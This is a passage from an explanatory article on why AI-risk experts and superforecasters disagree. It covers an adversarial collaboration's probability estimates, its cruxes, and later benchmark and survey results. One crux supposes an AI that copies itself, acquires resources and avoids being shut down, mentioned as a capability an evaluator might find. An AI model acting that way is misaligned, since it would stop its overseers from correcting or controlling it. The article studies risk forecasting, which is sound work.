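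One possible explanation was that the participants had not engaged with one another closely enough. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people chosen because they disagreed worked together to find out why (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

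| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to a leading crux would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

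Measuring changes in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they may be. If a discovery raised their estimate from 0.12 to 1 percent, the estimate would increase eightfold, but the gap would narrow by less than one point. To reach 20 percent, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. The discovery would be about eight times as likely, and two more of similar strength would take them well past 20 percent.

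The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result from its interview with Karger. If the sceptics' 30 percent risk were spread evenly over the thousand years, the chance of such an outcome before 2100 would be about 2.7 percent, more than 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the harm to come later, or to stop short of an existential catastrophe.

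The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about the speed of change and how well people would respond. The sceptics thought change would be slow enough for societies to adapt, and they wanted strong evidence before departing from historical base rates. The concerned group expected machines more capable than people to break with the historical pattern. Caplan and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2016. The study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), was published in *Risk Analysis*, and its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". It had only 22 participants, chosen for their disagreement, so it can't show how experts or economists in general would respond to the same arguments.

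### What later results have settled

By 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7 percent to the progress AI actually made on several benchmarks. The experts also underestimated this progress, but by less, giving it a probability of about 25 percent.

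Applying that factor in full to extinction would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38 percent to just under 1 percent. It probably should not apply in full, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it. The benchmarks are better evidence against low estimates that depended on AI remaining weak.

AI researchers as a group are more worried than either set of tournament forecasters. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey question had no 2100 deadline and covered more than extinction, so part of the difference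 from the tournament's 3 percent comes from the wording. Smith's 10 percent matches the researchers' figure but covers a different outcome, mostly a deliberately started plague that leaves survivors.
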